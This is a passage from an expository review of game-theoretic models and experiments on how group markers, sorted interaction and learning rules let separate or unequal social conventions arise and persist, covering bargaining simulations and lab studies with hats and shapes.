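The example also makes the better convention fairly easy to reach. Against a partner who is equally likely to play A or B, both actions have an average payoff of 1.25, so A is no riskier than B. In Anwar's game the better convention was riskier, and these simulations do not show whether learners would reach it there. *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (2011) studies a related rule, under which players keep an action as long as its payoff exceeds the level they aspire to, and also finds a tendency towards efficient outcomes.

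In some models, markers continue to affect behaviour even when the outcomes pay differently. One example is a bargaining model by Axtell, Epstein and Young, in which agents remember what partners with each marker have done.

### When it costs something to recognise a partner's group

In Rozzi's model, the two groups prefer different conventions. Players meet at random and get nothing if their actions differ. A player may have to give up some payoff to learn a partner's group, and a player who doesn't learn it must use the same action with everybody.

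In one of Rozzi's examples, a larger group has ten people and a smaller group has five. Members of the larger group get 10 for matching on their favourite action and 8 for matching on the other. Members of the smaller group get 15 for matching on their favourite and only 3 for matching on the other. If recognising groups doesn't reduce anyone's payoff, then in the long run each group plays its own favourite internally, and everyone plays the smaller group's favourite when the groups meet. It takes three mistakes to upset this between-group convention but only one to upset the alternative. The smaller group's favourite prevails because its members care much more about the outcome. When the strengths of preference are reversed, the larger group's favourite prevails.

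Only the larger group, which gives way, needs to know which group a partner belongs to. Members of the smaller group play their favourite action with everyone, so the partner's group makes no difference to them. A member of the larger group has 14 possible partners, nine from the same group and five from the other. Playing the larger group's favourite with everyone earns an average of 9/14 × 10, or about 6.4 per meeting. Switching to the smaller group's favourite when meeting its members adds 5/14 × 8, or about 2.9. If learning a partner's group costs more than that, the player is better off not paying.

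The same calculation works for the simpler game in which a match scores 1 + δ. If someone who mostly meets their own group adapts to the other group, they gain δ times the share of their meetings that are with that other group. In the main simulations of Ozaita and colleagues, this gain would be 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.125 per meeting. People who rarely meet outsiders therefore have little reason to put effort into recognising them.

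Conditional behaviour disappears if the price is high enough, which in Rozzi's example means above about 5.1 per meeting. Everyone may then play the same action, so one group uses a convention it dislikes even among its own members. Alternatively, each group may play its own favourite with everybody, in which case 50 of the 105 possible pairs fail to match. In general, this second outcome lasts in the long run if both groups have strong enough preferences or are close enough in size. For intermediate prices, Rozzi does not determine exactly when a single convention replaces conditional behaviour.

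With greetings, where neither group has a favourite, a high price would simply bring back the single convention if people meet at random.

Learning someone's preference can take effort rather than money, as in Rozzi's example of looking at their Facebook wall to find out whether they would rather watch football or go to the cinema. Even when a marker is in plain view, keeping a separate habit for each kind of partner takes some effort. Ozaita and colleagues suggest that this effort can outweigh the benefit, and in their experiment nearly every group of people settled on one action for everybody.

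## When does sorted interaction keep two conventions alive?

People can use one action with everybody if keeping a separate habit for each kind of partner is too much trouble. A marker can still affect whom they meet, but it no longer affects how they act. Whether this sorting keeps two conventions alive depends on whether people can change their markers and on whom they learn from.

### When nobody can change their marker

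Suppose markers are fixed and people learn only from their own payoffs. Everyone in the larger group, which makes up a share x of the population, plays A, and everyone in the smaller group plays B. A member of the smaller group meets the larger group in a share ex of all meetings. Playing B with everybody then earns 1 + δ(1 − ex) on average, and playing A with everybody earns 1 + δex. B is the better choice if

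ex < 1/2

This condition follows from the payoff table. It means the smaller group keeps its convention as long as its members meet each other more than half the time. The larger group's convention always survives, because the share of its members' meetings that are with outsiders, e(1 − x), is always below one half. The size of δ affects how much a person would lose by switching, but not whether the convention survives.

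In a town where x is 0.7 and δ is 0.5, suppose first that e is 0.6, so ex is 0.42. A member of the smaller group earns 1.29 by playing B and would earn 1.21 by playing A, so B survives. If e is 0.8 instead, ex is 0.56, and the same person earns 1.22 by playing B and would earn 1.28 by playing A. Members of the smaller group start to switch, and soon the whole town plays A.

The smaller group can keep its own convention as long as e is no higher than 1/(2x). This limit is 0.71 when x is 0.7 and 0.56 when x is 0.9, and it never falls below 0.5. Even a very small group can therefore keep its convention if fewer than half of all meetings ignore markers, but no smaller group can if all of them do (e = 1). The agents that Ozaita and colleagues simulated could keep two conventions under random mixing only because they adjusted their behaviour to their partner's marker.

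In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) proves a more general result for players who each have a fixed set of neighbours and must use one action with all of them. A group is p-cohesive if at least a share p of each member's neighbours are also in the group. Suppose A is a best choice for anyone when at least a share q of their neighbours play A. Then one group can keep playing A while everyone else plays B if that group is q-cohesive and the rest of the population is (1 − q)-cohesive. If the conventions are equally good, q is one half. The smaller group in the town has a cohesion of 1 − ex, so we get the same condition as before.

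Morris's version also applies when one convention is better than the other. In the game where matching on A gives 3 and matching on B gives 2, q is 0.4. A smaller group that plays B then needs at least 60% of its meetings to be internal, so it would lose its convention in the town with e = 0.6, where only 58% are. If the smaller group plays A, 40% is enough, so it could keep A even at e = 0.8, where its members would meet outsiders more often than each other.

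The condition must hold for every member of a group, not just on average. On a line where people meet only the two neighbours next to them, a person at the edge of a group has half their neighbours outside it, so no group is more than ½-cohesive. Any convention with even a slight advantage can spread along the whole line. Morris contrasts this with a chain of regions, in which everyone knows everyone in their own region and one person in each of the two neighbouring regions. If each region has nine people, a convention can spread from a few regions to the rest only if people adopt it once a tenth of their neighbours have. Real groups probably contain some members who mostly meet outsiders. Those members would switch first, leaving their friends with fewer partners who play B.

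### How many mistakes the smaller group can survive

When ex is below one half, nobody gains by switching alone, but several simultaneous mistakes can still end the smaller group's convention, B. Suppose the town has 100 people, 30 of them in the smaller group, and e is 0.6. Members of the smaller group then meet A players 42% of the time. If about five of them play A by mistake in the same round, A becomes the better choice for the rest of the group. Once everyone plays A, about 26 of the 30 would have to play B by mistake in the same round to bring B back.

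The divided state is therefore not stochastically stable. If mistakes are very rare, the town will spend almost all its time with a single convention, though it may take a long time to reach one. If each person errs 1% of the time, five or more of the 30 will err in the same round about once every 86,000 rounds, or once in 240 years at one round a day. In a town of 1,000 with the same proportions, the change would take about 42 simultaneous mistakes among 300 people, which would practically never happen. Sorting thus protects large minorities much better than small ones, although ex is the same for both.

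### When people copy markers as well as behaviour

People can change many markers, such as clothing and, with more effort, accent. In the model by McElreath and colleagues, people copy both markers and behaviour from others, preferring those who do well. The population lives in several large groups, here called villages to distinguish them from groups that share a marker. People meet only others from their own village, and e is again how often they meet without regard to markers. Each combination of marker and behaviour then spreads or shrinks in proportion to its average payoff relative to the village average.

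Let p be the share of a village that plays A, and let q be the share that wears a red badge instead of a blue one. The covariance D measures how closely badge and behaviour go together. It is the share of people who both play A and wear red, minus pq, the share we would expect if the two were unrelated. The correlation R is the same quantity on a scale from −1 to 1:

R = D / √(UV), where U = p(1 − p) and V = q(1 − q)

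If R is 0, a badge gives no clue to its wearer's behaviour. If R is 1, everyone in red plays A and everyone in blue plays B. In this notation, the share of A players changes each round by

Δp = δU(2p − 1)[1 − (1 − e)R²]

The term δ(2p − 1) is the usual advantage of the more common behaviour, and U slows the change when almost everyone already behaves alike. (The equation omits the average payoff, by which the imitation rule divides, so it is most accurate when δ is small.) The part in square brackets shows how much of the majority's advantage remains after sorting:

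| | R = 0 | R = 0.64 | R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e = 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **e = 0.3** | 1 | 0.71 | 0.3 |
| **e = 0** | 1 | 0.59 | 0 |

Sorting does not protect the rarer behaviour if badges are unrelated to behaviour, because people who seek out their own badge meet the same mix of behaviour as everyone else. Badges that predict behaviour don't help either if people ignore them when choosing whom to meet. The rarer behaviour's disadvantage disappears only if badges predict behaviour perfectly and people meet only others with the same badge.

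When D is small, the share of red badges changes by

Δq ≈ 2δD(2p − 1)(1 − e/2)

A red badge has no effect of its own on payoffs. But if red is more common among A players and most of the village plays A, people who copy successful villagers will often copy a red badge along with the behaviour, so red spreads. If D is zero, neither badge becomes more common, so the process needs some initial link between badge and behaviour.

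### Why migration creates the link

Migration can provide this link. Each round, migrants from neighbouring villages replace a share m of the population, which changes the covariance by

ΔD = m[D̄ − D + (p̄ − p)(q̄ − q)]

The bars denote averages in the villages the migrants come from. Even if badge and behaviour are unrelated within every village, the last term creates a covariance as long as the villages differ in both.

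McElreath and colleagues give the example of two villages. In one, 90% of people play A and 90% wear red, and in the other only 10% do each. Within each village, the badge is useless as a clue. In the first, a person in red plays A nine times in ten, but so does a person in blue. Efferson and Lalive, in *the evolution of ethnic markers in the lab*, show the same arithmetic with coloured shapes. Applied to badges, it gives these numbers for every 100 people:

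| | First village | Second village | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red, plays A** | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| **Red, plays B** | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| **Blue, plays A** | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| **Blue, plays B** | 1 | 81 | 82 |

If the villages merge completely, 164 of the 200 people, or 82%, either wear red and play A or wear blue and play B. Among people in red, 82% now play A, compared with only 18% of people in blue. The badge has become a good clue to what someone plays, although nobody has changed their badge or behaviour. The covariance is 0.16 and R is 0.64, the value in the middle column of the earlier table.

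The link between marker and behaviour weakens whenever someone takes their marker from one person and their behaviour from another, which McElreath and colleagues call recombination. A newcomer might pick up the local accent at work but still greet people as their parents did. Recombination does not change how common each marker or behaviour is, but it reduces the covariance between them at a rate proportional to r, a measure of how often people copy in this way.

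But migration also makes the villages more alike. It can create a link only if the villages differ in behaviour, and they stay different only if copying restores the local majority faster than migrants dilute it. If δ is 0.5, there are two villages of equal size, and badges are uninformative, the imitation rule implies that migrants must replace less than about 8% of each village per round. Above this limit, both villages end up with the same behaviour.

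### Which populations become marked

The equations are too complex to solve together, so McElreath and colleagues ran simulations. In one, 55% of the first village and 45% of the second initially played A, while 80% of the first and 70% of the second wore the same badge. The other settings were m = 0.025, e = 0.25 and r = 0.1. The first village eventually adopted A and the more common badge. The second adopted B and the other badge, which only 30% of its people had worn at the start. So a small difference between the villages was enough to reverse a large majority within one of them.

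To see how general this was, the researchers ran 100 simulations for each combination of settings, varying some parameters and holding the rest at m = 0.01, e = 0.3, r = 0.01 and δ = 0.5. Whenever the villages kept different behaviours, they also developed different markers, unless recombination or e was too high. In that case, the behaviours could still differ, but the markers did not. Villages that behaved alike never developed different markers.

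Marked groups formed from random starting points more often with six villages than with two, because six villages are less likely to all favour the same behaviour at the start. The results also held when the conventions' payoffs were far from equal.

In a ring of ten villages, the link between marker and behaviour was strongest at the borders between regions with different customs. Deep inside a region, almost everyone behaves alike, so there is little variation for a marker to predict. McElreath and colleagues mention data from the Lake Baringo area of Kenya that seem to fit this pattern, but consider them inadequate for a test.

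All of this assumes villages large enough that chance matters little. Nathan Rollins, who built an agent-based version of the model by McElreath and colleagues, needed at least 1,000 agents in each group to replicate its results accurately. Real villages are often smaller, and in them chance could erase a weak link between marker and convention before copying strengthens it.

### What happens when the villages blend

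McElreath and colleagues found that marked groups need spatial separation to form but not necessarily to last. They repeated the simulation of two villages with perfect sorting (e = 0) and no recombination (r = 0). The link between badge and behaviour grew so strong that the rarer behaviour was no longer at a disadvantage. Migration then mixed the villages until they were identical, but both conventions survived in each village, marked by different badges.

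The paper describes this case as accurate sorting but gives "e ≈ 1". By the paper's own definition, e = 1 means random meetings, so this must be a mistake for e close to 0, the value used in the simulation.

Both conventions can survive in a fully mixed population only under strict conditions. Suppose the link is perfect and a share x of people wear red and play A. Someone in red matches in a share 1 − e(1 − x) of meetings and someone in blue in a share 1 − ex. The majority therefore earns more, by

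δe(2x − 1)

The majority earns more than the minority whenever x is above one half and e is above zero. People who copy the successful will then slowly abandon the rarer badge and behaviour together. In the town with x at 0.7, e at 0.6 and δ at 0.5, the majority earns 1.41 and the minority 1.29. Under the imitation rule, the majority grows from 70% to 99% of the population in 23 rounds. If e is only 0.01, the same change takes about 1,450 rounds.

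Recombination also hurts the smaller group more. When people in the town copy their badge from one person and their behaviour from another, 70% of those who choose blue pick up A, while only 30% of those who choose red pick up B. Members of the blue group therefore mismatch with each other more often, even if they never meet anyone in red.

McElreath and colleagues report that the blended state is stable only if both e and r are very small, and that with somewhat larger values both types persist through a long transition. In a single mixed population, the formula implies that the two types cannot coexist forever if e is positive, so when e is very small, one type probably declines too slowly to matter. Even at e = 0, nothing restores the balance after a chance change, and in a finite population one type would eventually disappear by chance.

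They also argue that natural selection would lower e and r where it could, because people do better if they seek out others with their own marker and learn markers and norms together. This would make blended populations more likely. But people often have reasons to deal with outsiders. Bunce and McElreath (2017), in *Interethnic Interaction, Strategic Bargaining Power, and the Dynamics of Cultural Norms*, criticize such models for imposing contact between groups from outside and never giving it any benefit of its own. In nearly all the societies that ethnographers and historians have described, people choose to have at least some contact with other groups.

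### Whom people learn from

The same town can keep or lose its second convention depending on how people learn. At e = 0.6, a member of the smaller group earns 1.29 by playing B and would earn 1.21 by switching to A without changing markers. Someone who learns from their own payoffs will therefore stay with B, but someone who copies successful people may switch to A because the larger group earns 1.41. If the marker is fixed, switching is a mistake, because the larger group earns more partly by meeting its own members, and the imitator would still meet the same people as before.

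| Marker | Whom people learn from | What happens to B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Themselves | It lasts |
| Fixed | Successful people with their own marker | It lasts |
| Fixed | Successful people with any marker | It disappears |
| Copied together with behaviour | Successful people with any marker | It disappears |

In the second case, people compare B players who earn 1.29 with any A players in their own group, who earn 1.21, so the condition is again ex < 1/2. In the third, both groups copy from the same pool and soon have the same mix of behaviour. The marker then no longer predicts behaviour, so sorting no longer protects B.

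Smaldino and Pérez Velilla (2025), in *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning*, examine when people benefit from learning mainly from those who share their marker. In their simulations, two intermixed groups benefit from different behaviours. A preference for similar teachers evolves if learning on one's own is error-prone, the groups differ enough and markers are fairly reliable. In a coordination model by Saunders, copying successful people often led to the best payoffs even without a preference for similar teachers. Smaldino and Pérez Velilla object that Saunders assumed strongly sorted meetings, so players got feedback mostly from their own kind. They add that everyone in that model could have done equally well by adopting the same behaviour.

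Parents can also limit whom children learn from. In Della Lena and Dindo's *An Economic Model of Acculturation under Strategic Complements and Substitutes* (2025), children learn partly from their parents and partly from the average behaviour in society. In a coordination game, two groups with strong, opposite traits keep those traits if parents can teach their children at no cost. The difference disappears if teaching is very costly, because society's influence then dominates, or if the game's payoffs vary from one meeting to the next. Unlike in pure coordination, people in this model have a reason to resist the majority, because they get some satisfaction from acting in line with their own culture.

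Sorting can even make coexistence harder when one group keeps growing from outside. Erten, van den Berg and Weissing (2018), in *Acculturation orientations affect the evolution of a multicultural society*, model a population of fixed size with steady immigration. A visible trait distinguishes immigrants from residents, and people may adopt the other trait after meeting someone who has it. If neither trait pays more, the immigrant trait settles at a share of

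m / (1 − m) ÷ (Δc × X)

Here m is the chance that the next event is an arrival instead of a meeting, X is the chance that an immigrant and a resident who meet will interact, and Δc is how much more reluctant residents are to change than immigrants. With m at 0.01 and Δc at 0.2, the immigrant trait settles at 10% if X is 0.5 and at 51% if X is 0.1. If X stays at 0.1 and Δc is halved, the formula gives more than 100%, so the resident trait dies out. New arrivals keep replacing residents, and only contact can turn enough immigrants into residents to offset this. Erten and colleagues found the same tendency when the more common trait was more beneficial, as in coordination. The result depends on continuous immigration, and they expect the immigrant trait to become rarer or vanish after a single wave.

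Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, raise a different doubt about copying the successful. In their model, everyone shares a slight bias towards certain behaviours. Copying successful people then preserves differences between groups only if the groups' environments reward different behaviours. Arbitrary differences last if groups reinforce their own norms. This is consistent with McElreath, Boyd and Richerson, because reinforcement here includes the better results people get from following the same norms as their partners. But it suggests that a small δ may not be enough when one convention comes more naturally to everybody.

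Field evidence from Peru fits the idea that contact and learning have different effects. Bunce and McElreath asked 74 residents of Tayakome, an indigenous Matsigenka community in the Amazon, about norms in areas such as trade, work, marriage and inheritance. Residents who had traded with the neighbouring Mestizos or worked among them for wages, even frequently, showed little sign of adopting Mestizo norms, while those who had attended Mestizo-run schools were more likely to hold them as adults. Age may be part of the reason, since children absorb norms more readily. Bunce and McElreath think bargaining power matters most, because a Matsigenka worker or customer has more say over an exchange than a pupil has in a classroom.

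## Can markers make the coexisting conventions unequal?

In the greeting game, nobody minds how many kisses a pair settles on as long as both people expect the same number. Many other conventions determine who gets what, such as which partner in a household does more of the work. The two people still have to coordinate, but some ways of coordinating benefit one of them much more than the other. If the larger share always goes to people with a particular marker, separate conventions can create something like a class system.

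### Dividing a pie

Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated agents who meet at random and divide a pie. Each agent demands 30%, 50% or 70% without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 100% or less, both agents get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. The table shows an agent's own payoff.

| | Partner demands 30 | Partner demands 50 | Partner demands 70 |
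|---|---|---|---|
| **You demand 30** | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **You demand 50** | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **You demand 70** | 70 | 0 | 0 |

If both agents demand 50, neither can gain by switching alone. The same is true if one demands 70 and the other 30. Either way, the agents use the whole pie.

Each agent remembers what its last m partners demanded and expects the next partner to behave like them. If a share a of those partners demanded 30 and a share b demanded 70, the agent expects:

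- 30 from demanding 30;
- 50(1 − b) from demanding 50;
- 70a from demanding 70.

An agent usually makes the demand with the highest expected payoff, but with probability ε it picks one of the three at random. Suppose it remembers ten partners, of whom four demanded 30, three demanded 50 and three demanded 70. Its expected payoffs from demanding 30, 50 and 70 are then 30, 35 and 28, so it will usually demand 50, half the total.

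### Equal sharing and the fractious state

When all agents look alike, equal sharing is the only norm that can sustain itself. If everyone remembers demands for 50, everyone demands 50, and the memories stay the same. The agents cannot settle on 70 for some and 30 for others, because two who meet cannot tell which of them should take 30. Equal sharing is also stochastically stable if memories are long enough and the population is large relative to memory length.

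However, the population may take a very long time to get there. From some starting points, it falls into what Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state, in which agents demand 70 or 30 but hardly ever 50. Two agents who both demand 70 get nothing, and two who both demand 30 leave 40% of the pie unclaimed, so the average share is about a quarter of the pie. Individual agents switch between the two demands, so no lasting classes form. In one run with 100 agents, where each agent had an average of one meeting per period, this state lasted more than a billion periods.

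The fractious state lasts because an agent who has never met a demand for 50 has no reason to make one. Given the payoffs, 50 can be the best demand only if at least 17% of remembered partners demanded it. At first, such demands come only from random choices, and an agent with a longer memory needs more of them close together. With ten agents and ε at 0.1, the average wait for equal sharing was over 100,000 periods when agents remembered 13 partners and about a million when they remembered 18. The wait also grew exponentially with the number of agents. *New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model* (Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues, 2011) repeated these simulations and found the same pattern.

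### How a marker assigns the roles

Axtell and colleagues then gave half the agents a dark marker and the other half a light one. All agents still followed the same rule, but each kept separate memories of dark and light partners. As with greetings, each kind of pair then had its own coordination problem. Two agents with the same marker still cannot tell who should give way, so equal sharing remains the only self-sustaining norm within each group. Three norms can sustain themselves between the groups: both demand 50, dark agents demand 70 and light agents 30, or light agents demand 70 and dark agents 30.

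The unequal conventions are possible because the marker gives two otherwise identical agents different roles. In Oberlin's telephone convention, who should call back depended on who had placed the call. Here, the markers determine who demands 70 and who demands 30. Cochran and O'Connor (2019) call this symmetry breaking in *Inequality and inequity in the emergence of conventions*.

Once dark agents expect to get 70, light agents do best by demanding only 30. If ε is 0.2, dark agents demand 70 from light ones about 87% of the time, so a light agent averages 30 by demanding 30 and less than 7 by demanding 50. The convention therefore lasts even if nobody is prejudiced or believes that light agents deserve less.

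Axtell and colleagues show four runs, each with 100 agents, a memory of 20 partners and ε at 0.2. The runs differ only in their random starting points and chance events.

| Periods | Among dark agents | Among light agents | Between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | equal | equal | equal |
| 150 | equal | fractious | equal |
| 225 | equal | equal | dark agents get more |
| 260 | equal | fractious | dark agents get more |

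In the last run, light agents both give way to dark ones and waste much of the pie when they meet each other.

Equal sharing within and between the groups remains the most stable outcome in the very long run, because it takes more mistakes to change an agent's behaviour under equal sharing than under the unequal convention. Under the unequal convention, a dark agent who remembers 20 light partners will ask for only 50 once six of them have demanded 50, because demanding 70 then yields an average of 49. Under equal sharing, an agent will lower its demand only if more than eight of 20 partners have demanded 70.

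Even so, the unequal convention can last so long that Axtell and colleagues did not try to measure its duration. With ten agents of each kind, a memory of ten and ε at 0.1, changes to equal sharing were still too rare to study systematically. Without markers, the population had sometimes left the fractious state within about a thousand periods.

### How often unequal conventions arise

The four runs show that unequal conventions can arise, but not how often. Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues found none with the original settings, although they had checked with Axtell that their agents followed the same rule. They saw one only after reducing the population to 20 agents and the memory to five partners. Inequality between groups therefore seems possible but rare in the original model.

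It became much more common when agents followed a simpler rule and replied only to the most frequent demand they remembered. The agent in the earlier example, who remembers four demands for 30, three for 50 and three for 70, would demand 70, although 50 has a higher expected payoff. Agents using this rule overlook the main advantage of demanding 50, which is that it succeeds against two of the three possible demands.

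Poza, Santos and colleagues (2011), in *Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices*, used the simpler rule on a grid where each of 100 agents met only its eight neighbours. All the earlier outcomes recurred, and about 81% of 10,000 runs ended in some combination of them. In many of the remaining runs, agents with the same marker formed clusters with few links to one another, and neighbouring clusters kept different norms. Agents at the borders often switched between demands, which helped stop either norm from spreading. Members of one group can therefore share equally among themselves in one place and quarrel in another.

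Weisbuch (2017), in *Persistence of discrimination*, questions whether the model explains how inequality begins. Weisbuch's agents learn from their own profits instead of their partners' demands. Each agent keeps a score J for each of its three possible demands. After a meeting, all three scores shrink by a fraction γ, and the agent adds its profit to the score of the demand it made. It then chooses demand j with probability

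P(j) = exp(βJⱼ) / [exp(βJ₃₀) + exp(βJ₅₀) + exp(βJ₇₀)]

A larger β makes the agent favour its highest-scoring demand more strongly. Random choices therefore become rare once one demand is clearly ahead, whereas Axtell's agents make them at a constant rate.

With this rule, an unequal convention between the groups is fully stable, but the groups reach it only if their initial habits lean that way. Weisbuch concludes that the model explains why discrimination persists but not why it emerges, and suggests wars and invasions as possible origins. The fractious state never appeared, and Weisbuch suspects it depends on the constant rate of random choices in the earlier models.

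But *Lattice Dynamics of Inequity* (Weisbuch, 2018), a later paper by the same author, finds that unequal sharing can arise on a grid without markers or a biased start. If each agent has four neighbours, some areas come to resemble a chessboard, with agents on the black squares demanding 70% and those on the white squares 30%. Agents always meet the same neighbours, so their positions can serve as markers. When the low demand is much below 30%, these patterns collapse and everyone demands half. In longer simulations, equal sharing also takes over under a wider range of settings, which fits the original prediction about the very long run.

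### Unequal rewards for equal work

An unequal division may be fair if one person did more of the work. Cochran and O'Connor therefore added an earlier stage in which two agents decide how much effort to put into a joint project. A small, medium or large effort leaves an agent with 6, 5 or 4 units. The project fails if both agents make a small effort, or if one makes a small effort and the other a medium one. If it succeeds, the agents divide a product worth 10, and each demands 4, 5 or 6.

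The two groups were identical except for their markers, and agents copied successful members of their own group. In 100 million runs from random starting points, only 31% ended with a between-group convention that rewarded effort fairly. In 19% of runs, one group made a large effort for the small share of the product, while the other made a small effort and took the large share. Agents did somewhat better when they could adjust their demands to what the partner had contributed, but 56% of runs still ended unfairly. Without markers, the most common result, in 60% of runs, was that everyone made a medium effort and demanded half.

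These results seem to contradict Weisbuch's finding that inequality needs a biased start, largely because the two models randomize the start differently. Cochran and O'Connor gave each group a random mix of strategies, so one group often began with many more aggressive members than the other. Weisbuch drew each agent's habits separately, and in groups of 100 these individual differences mostly average out. Both models amplify an initial difference between groups, but Weisbuch's is likely to start with a smaller one. Chance differences are bigger in small groups, and in a version of their model with individual agents, Cochran and O'Connor found that smaller populations were more likely to end up with unfair conventions.

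The sizes of the demands matter too. Against a partner who is equally likely to make any of the three, demands of 30, 50 and 70 yield 30, 33 and 23 on average, so asking for half is best. With demands of 40, 50 and 60, the averages are 40, 33 and 20, so the lowest demand is best and a group that learns quickly will start by making it.

Markers may put small groups at a disadvantage. O'Connor argues in *The cultural Red King effect* that a minority tends to get less because its members meet the majority often, while members of the majority rarely meet them. The minority may therefore learn to make low demands before the majority has learned much about it, and the majority can then learn to take advantage. In a post for Oxford University Press (2020), O'Connor describes an experiment in which smaller groups of people earned significantly less from bargaining, but cautions that it was small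 and not definitive.

None of these models measures how much of any real pay gap arose this way. O'Connor (2017), in *Modeling Minimal Conditions for Inequity*, argues that they are useful even if they leave out the actual causes, because they show how little is needed to produce unfair conventions. If markers, conditional behaviour and learning are enough, ending prejudice might not end the unfairness.

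### When people can change or blur their markers

In pure coordination, people have no reason to fake their markers, but an unequal convention gives the disadvantaged group a reason to. Suppose the groups are equally large, meetings are random, and light agents get 50 from each other and 30 from dark agents. A light agent then averages 40, while one who passed as dark could get 50 from dark agents and 70 from light ones, for an average of 60.

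Popa-Wyatt, Muhlenbernd and colleagues simulated 50 red and 50 blue agents in *Fairness and Signaling in Bargaining Games*. Each agent had a 2% chance per round of copying another agent's marker. Equal sharing became much more common, even when blue agents had more bargaining power because they lost less if a bargain failed. It was also common when only red agents could change markers. When only blue agents could change theirs, they kept their markers distinct and usually got the larger share.

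Unreliable markers had a similar effect. When markers always revealed an agent's group and blue agents had much more power, the blue group got the larger share in over 70% of runs. But when each group showed its usual marker only three quarters of the time, at least 95% of runs ended in equal sharing. Mistaking blue agents for red did more to prevent inequality than mistaking red agents for blue. A blue agent mistaken for a red one still demands the larger share, but so does the partner, and the bargain fails.

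## Do people form separate conventions when markers are visible?

Simulated agents often learn a separate convention for each kind of pair, even if their markers mean nothing at first. People in experiments have mostly ignored such markers and settled on one convention for everybody. They kept two conventions when some had a reason to prefer a different action and people could influence whom they met.

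### Markers without a meaning

Ozaita and colleagues tested the predictions of their learning model on 360 volunteers in June 2021. Each volunteer joined an online group of 10 or 20 people and received a blue or yellow virtual hat that never changed. In every round, the software paired people at random and showed them each other's hats, and each person then chose one of two actions. Both players gained 1 point if their actions matched and lost half a point if they didn't. One passage in the paper gives a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, which would not change anyone's best choice. The game lasted 75 rounds, and players could not communicate.

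In half of the 24 groups, people met partners with their own hat colour 50% of the time, as they would with random mixing (e = 1). In the other half, they did so 75% of the time (e = 0.5). The researchers preregistered eight hypotheses, the main one being that people would come to choose different actions for partners with different hats.

In almost every group, people did not form separate conventions. Ozaita and colleagues name two exceptions, both groups of 20, one with random and one with sorted meetings. In a group of ten, people with different hat colours began to settle on different actions, but then one action started to take over. These results are far from what the 2020 model would lead us to expect. If each kind of pair had settled on an action independently, about 18 of the 24 groups would have used the hats in some way, and the rest would have used one action for everybody.

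The paper's main graph compares how often each player matched partners with the same hat colour and partners with the other colour. A high score with both colours does not prove that players ignored the hats, because players who had learned a separate convention for each kind of pair would also match everybody. A second graph is more useful because it separates matches on the group's most popular action from matches on the other action. In three of the groups of ten, virtually all matches were on the popular action. Both graphs cover only the first 40 rounds.

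Ozaita and colleagues also compared the results with two versions of their learning model. Agents in one version had a separate habit for each hat colour, while those in the other had a single habit for everyone. The single-habit version reproduced the players' matching rates better, both for individual groups and for groups of the same kind taken together.

Lack of practice may be part of the reason. With sorted meetings, a player met the other colour only about 19 times in 75 rounds, while each agent in the 2020 simulations had 4,000 interactions. Someone who applies the same habit to both colours can learn from all 75 rounds. If most players do this, the group will settle on one convention, as a population without markers does.

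Indifference to the outcome is a less likely explanation. Players repeatedly rated the two payoffs on a seven-point scale, and 92% of the time they rated a match higher than a mismatch. Their ratings also changed little over time. But the ratings don't measure what payoff a player expected, so we can't tell how many players had the moderate aspirations that the model requires.

The hats do not seem to have created much loyalty either. After the game, players estimated the number of dots in a picture. They saw two suggested answers, one from each hat-colour group, and did not significantly favour their own group's answer. Ozaita and colleagues deliberately chose meaningless markers, and caution that markers with a personal or social meaning might have a greater effect.

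### How a marker can gain a meaning

Efferson, Lalive and Fehr (2008), in *The Coevolution of Cultural Groups and Ingroup Favoritism*, also started with meaningless markers, but gave some players a reason to behave differently from others. They split each population of ten people in half. In one half, players earned 41 points for matching on A and 21 for matching on B. In the other half, the payoffs were reversed. Players always earned 1 point for a mismatch, and nobody knew which half they were in.

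Each of the 80 periods had four stages:

1. Every player chose A or B, and also chose a triangle or a circle to display.
2. The computer swapped one random player from each half. Everyone knew about the swap but not who had moved.
3. Every player asked for either a random partner with the same shape or any random partner. Both options were limited to the player's current half.
4. The pairs played with the actions they had already chosen.

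Players chose an action before they had a partner, so they could not adapt it to the partner's shape. Shapes could only affect whom they met, so this experiment tested sorted interaction. In the experiment with hats, players saw their partner's hat before acting but had no say in the pairing, so it tested conditional behaviour.

The shapes gained a meaning. By the last five periods, 87% of players were asking for a partner with their own shape. In a control treatment, the computer replaced everyone's chosen shape with a random one, and only about half of the players asked for the same shape. Over the whole game, players earned an average of 27.5 points per period when they kept their chosen shapes and 20.8 in the control.

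At the start, shapes predicted behaviour no better than in the control. But players tended either to keep both their action and their shape or to change both, especially when they had just matched on the action that paid more in their half. This is the opposite of the recombination that weakens markers in the model by McElreath and colleagues. A successful player who chose A and a triangle would usually choose both again, so a slight initial link between A and triangles could grow. Asking for a partner with the same shape then became a good way to avoid a mismatch.

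Even so, the players could have earned more on average with a single convention. If all ten had always chosen A, five would have earned 41 points and five 21, for an average of 31. But the actual average of 27.5 includes the early periods, when the shapes were not yet very useful.

In a second experiment, Efferson and colleagues deducted 1 point whenever a player asked for and got a partner with the same shape. This separated people who found the shapes useful from people who chose their own shape because they lost no points by doing so.

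| Treatment | Players asking for their own shape in later periods |
|---|---|
| The halves have different payoffs, and players can change shape | 55–60% |
| Every match pays 21, and players can change shape | 15–25% |
| The halves have different payoffs, but players keep their first shape | 15–25% |

When every match was worth 21 points, all players soon chose A in both halves. This agrees with the result for hats, even though these players could choose their shape and ask for similar partners. Because everyone chose A, a player's shape did not help predict their choice, and fewer and fewer players paid for a partner with the same shape.

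When players could not change their shape, the shapes also did not come to indicate which action a player would choose, although the two halves still rewarded different actions. Efferson and colleagues compare these shapes to race, which people often see as unchangeable. But the result depends heavily on players moving between halves, because those who moved had good reason to change actions but had to keep their old shape. If people stay in the same group, or have lasting preferences, a fixed marker can be a reliable guide to what they will do.

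### When people can choose their partners

*Integration and diversity* (Goyal, Hernández and colleagues, 2021) used fixed markers of this kind. Each group had 15 people, eight with a circle and seven with a triangle. Players with circles preferred to match on "up", and players with triangles preferred to match on "down". In each of the game's 20 rounds, a player had to use the same action with all partners.

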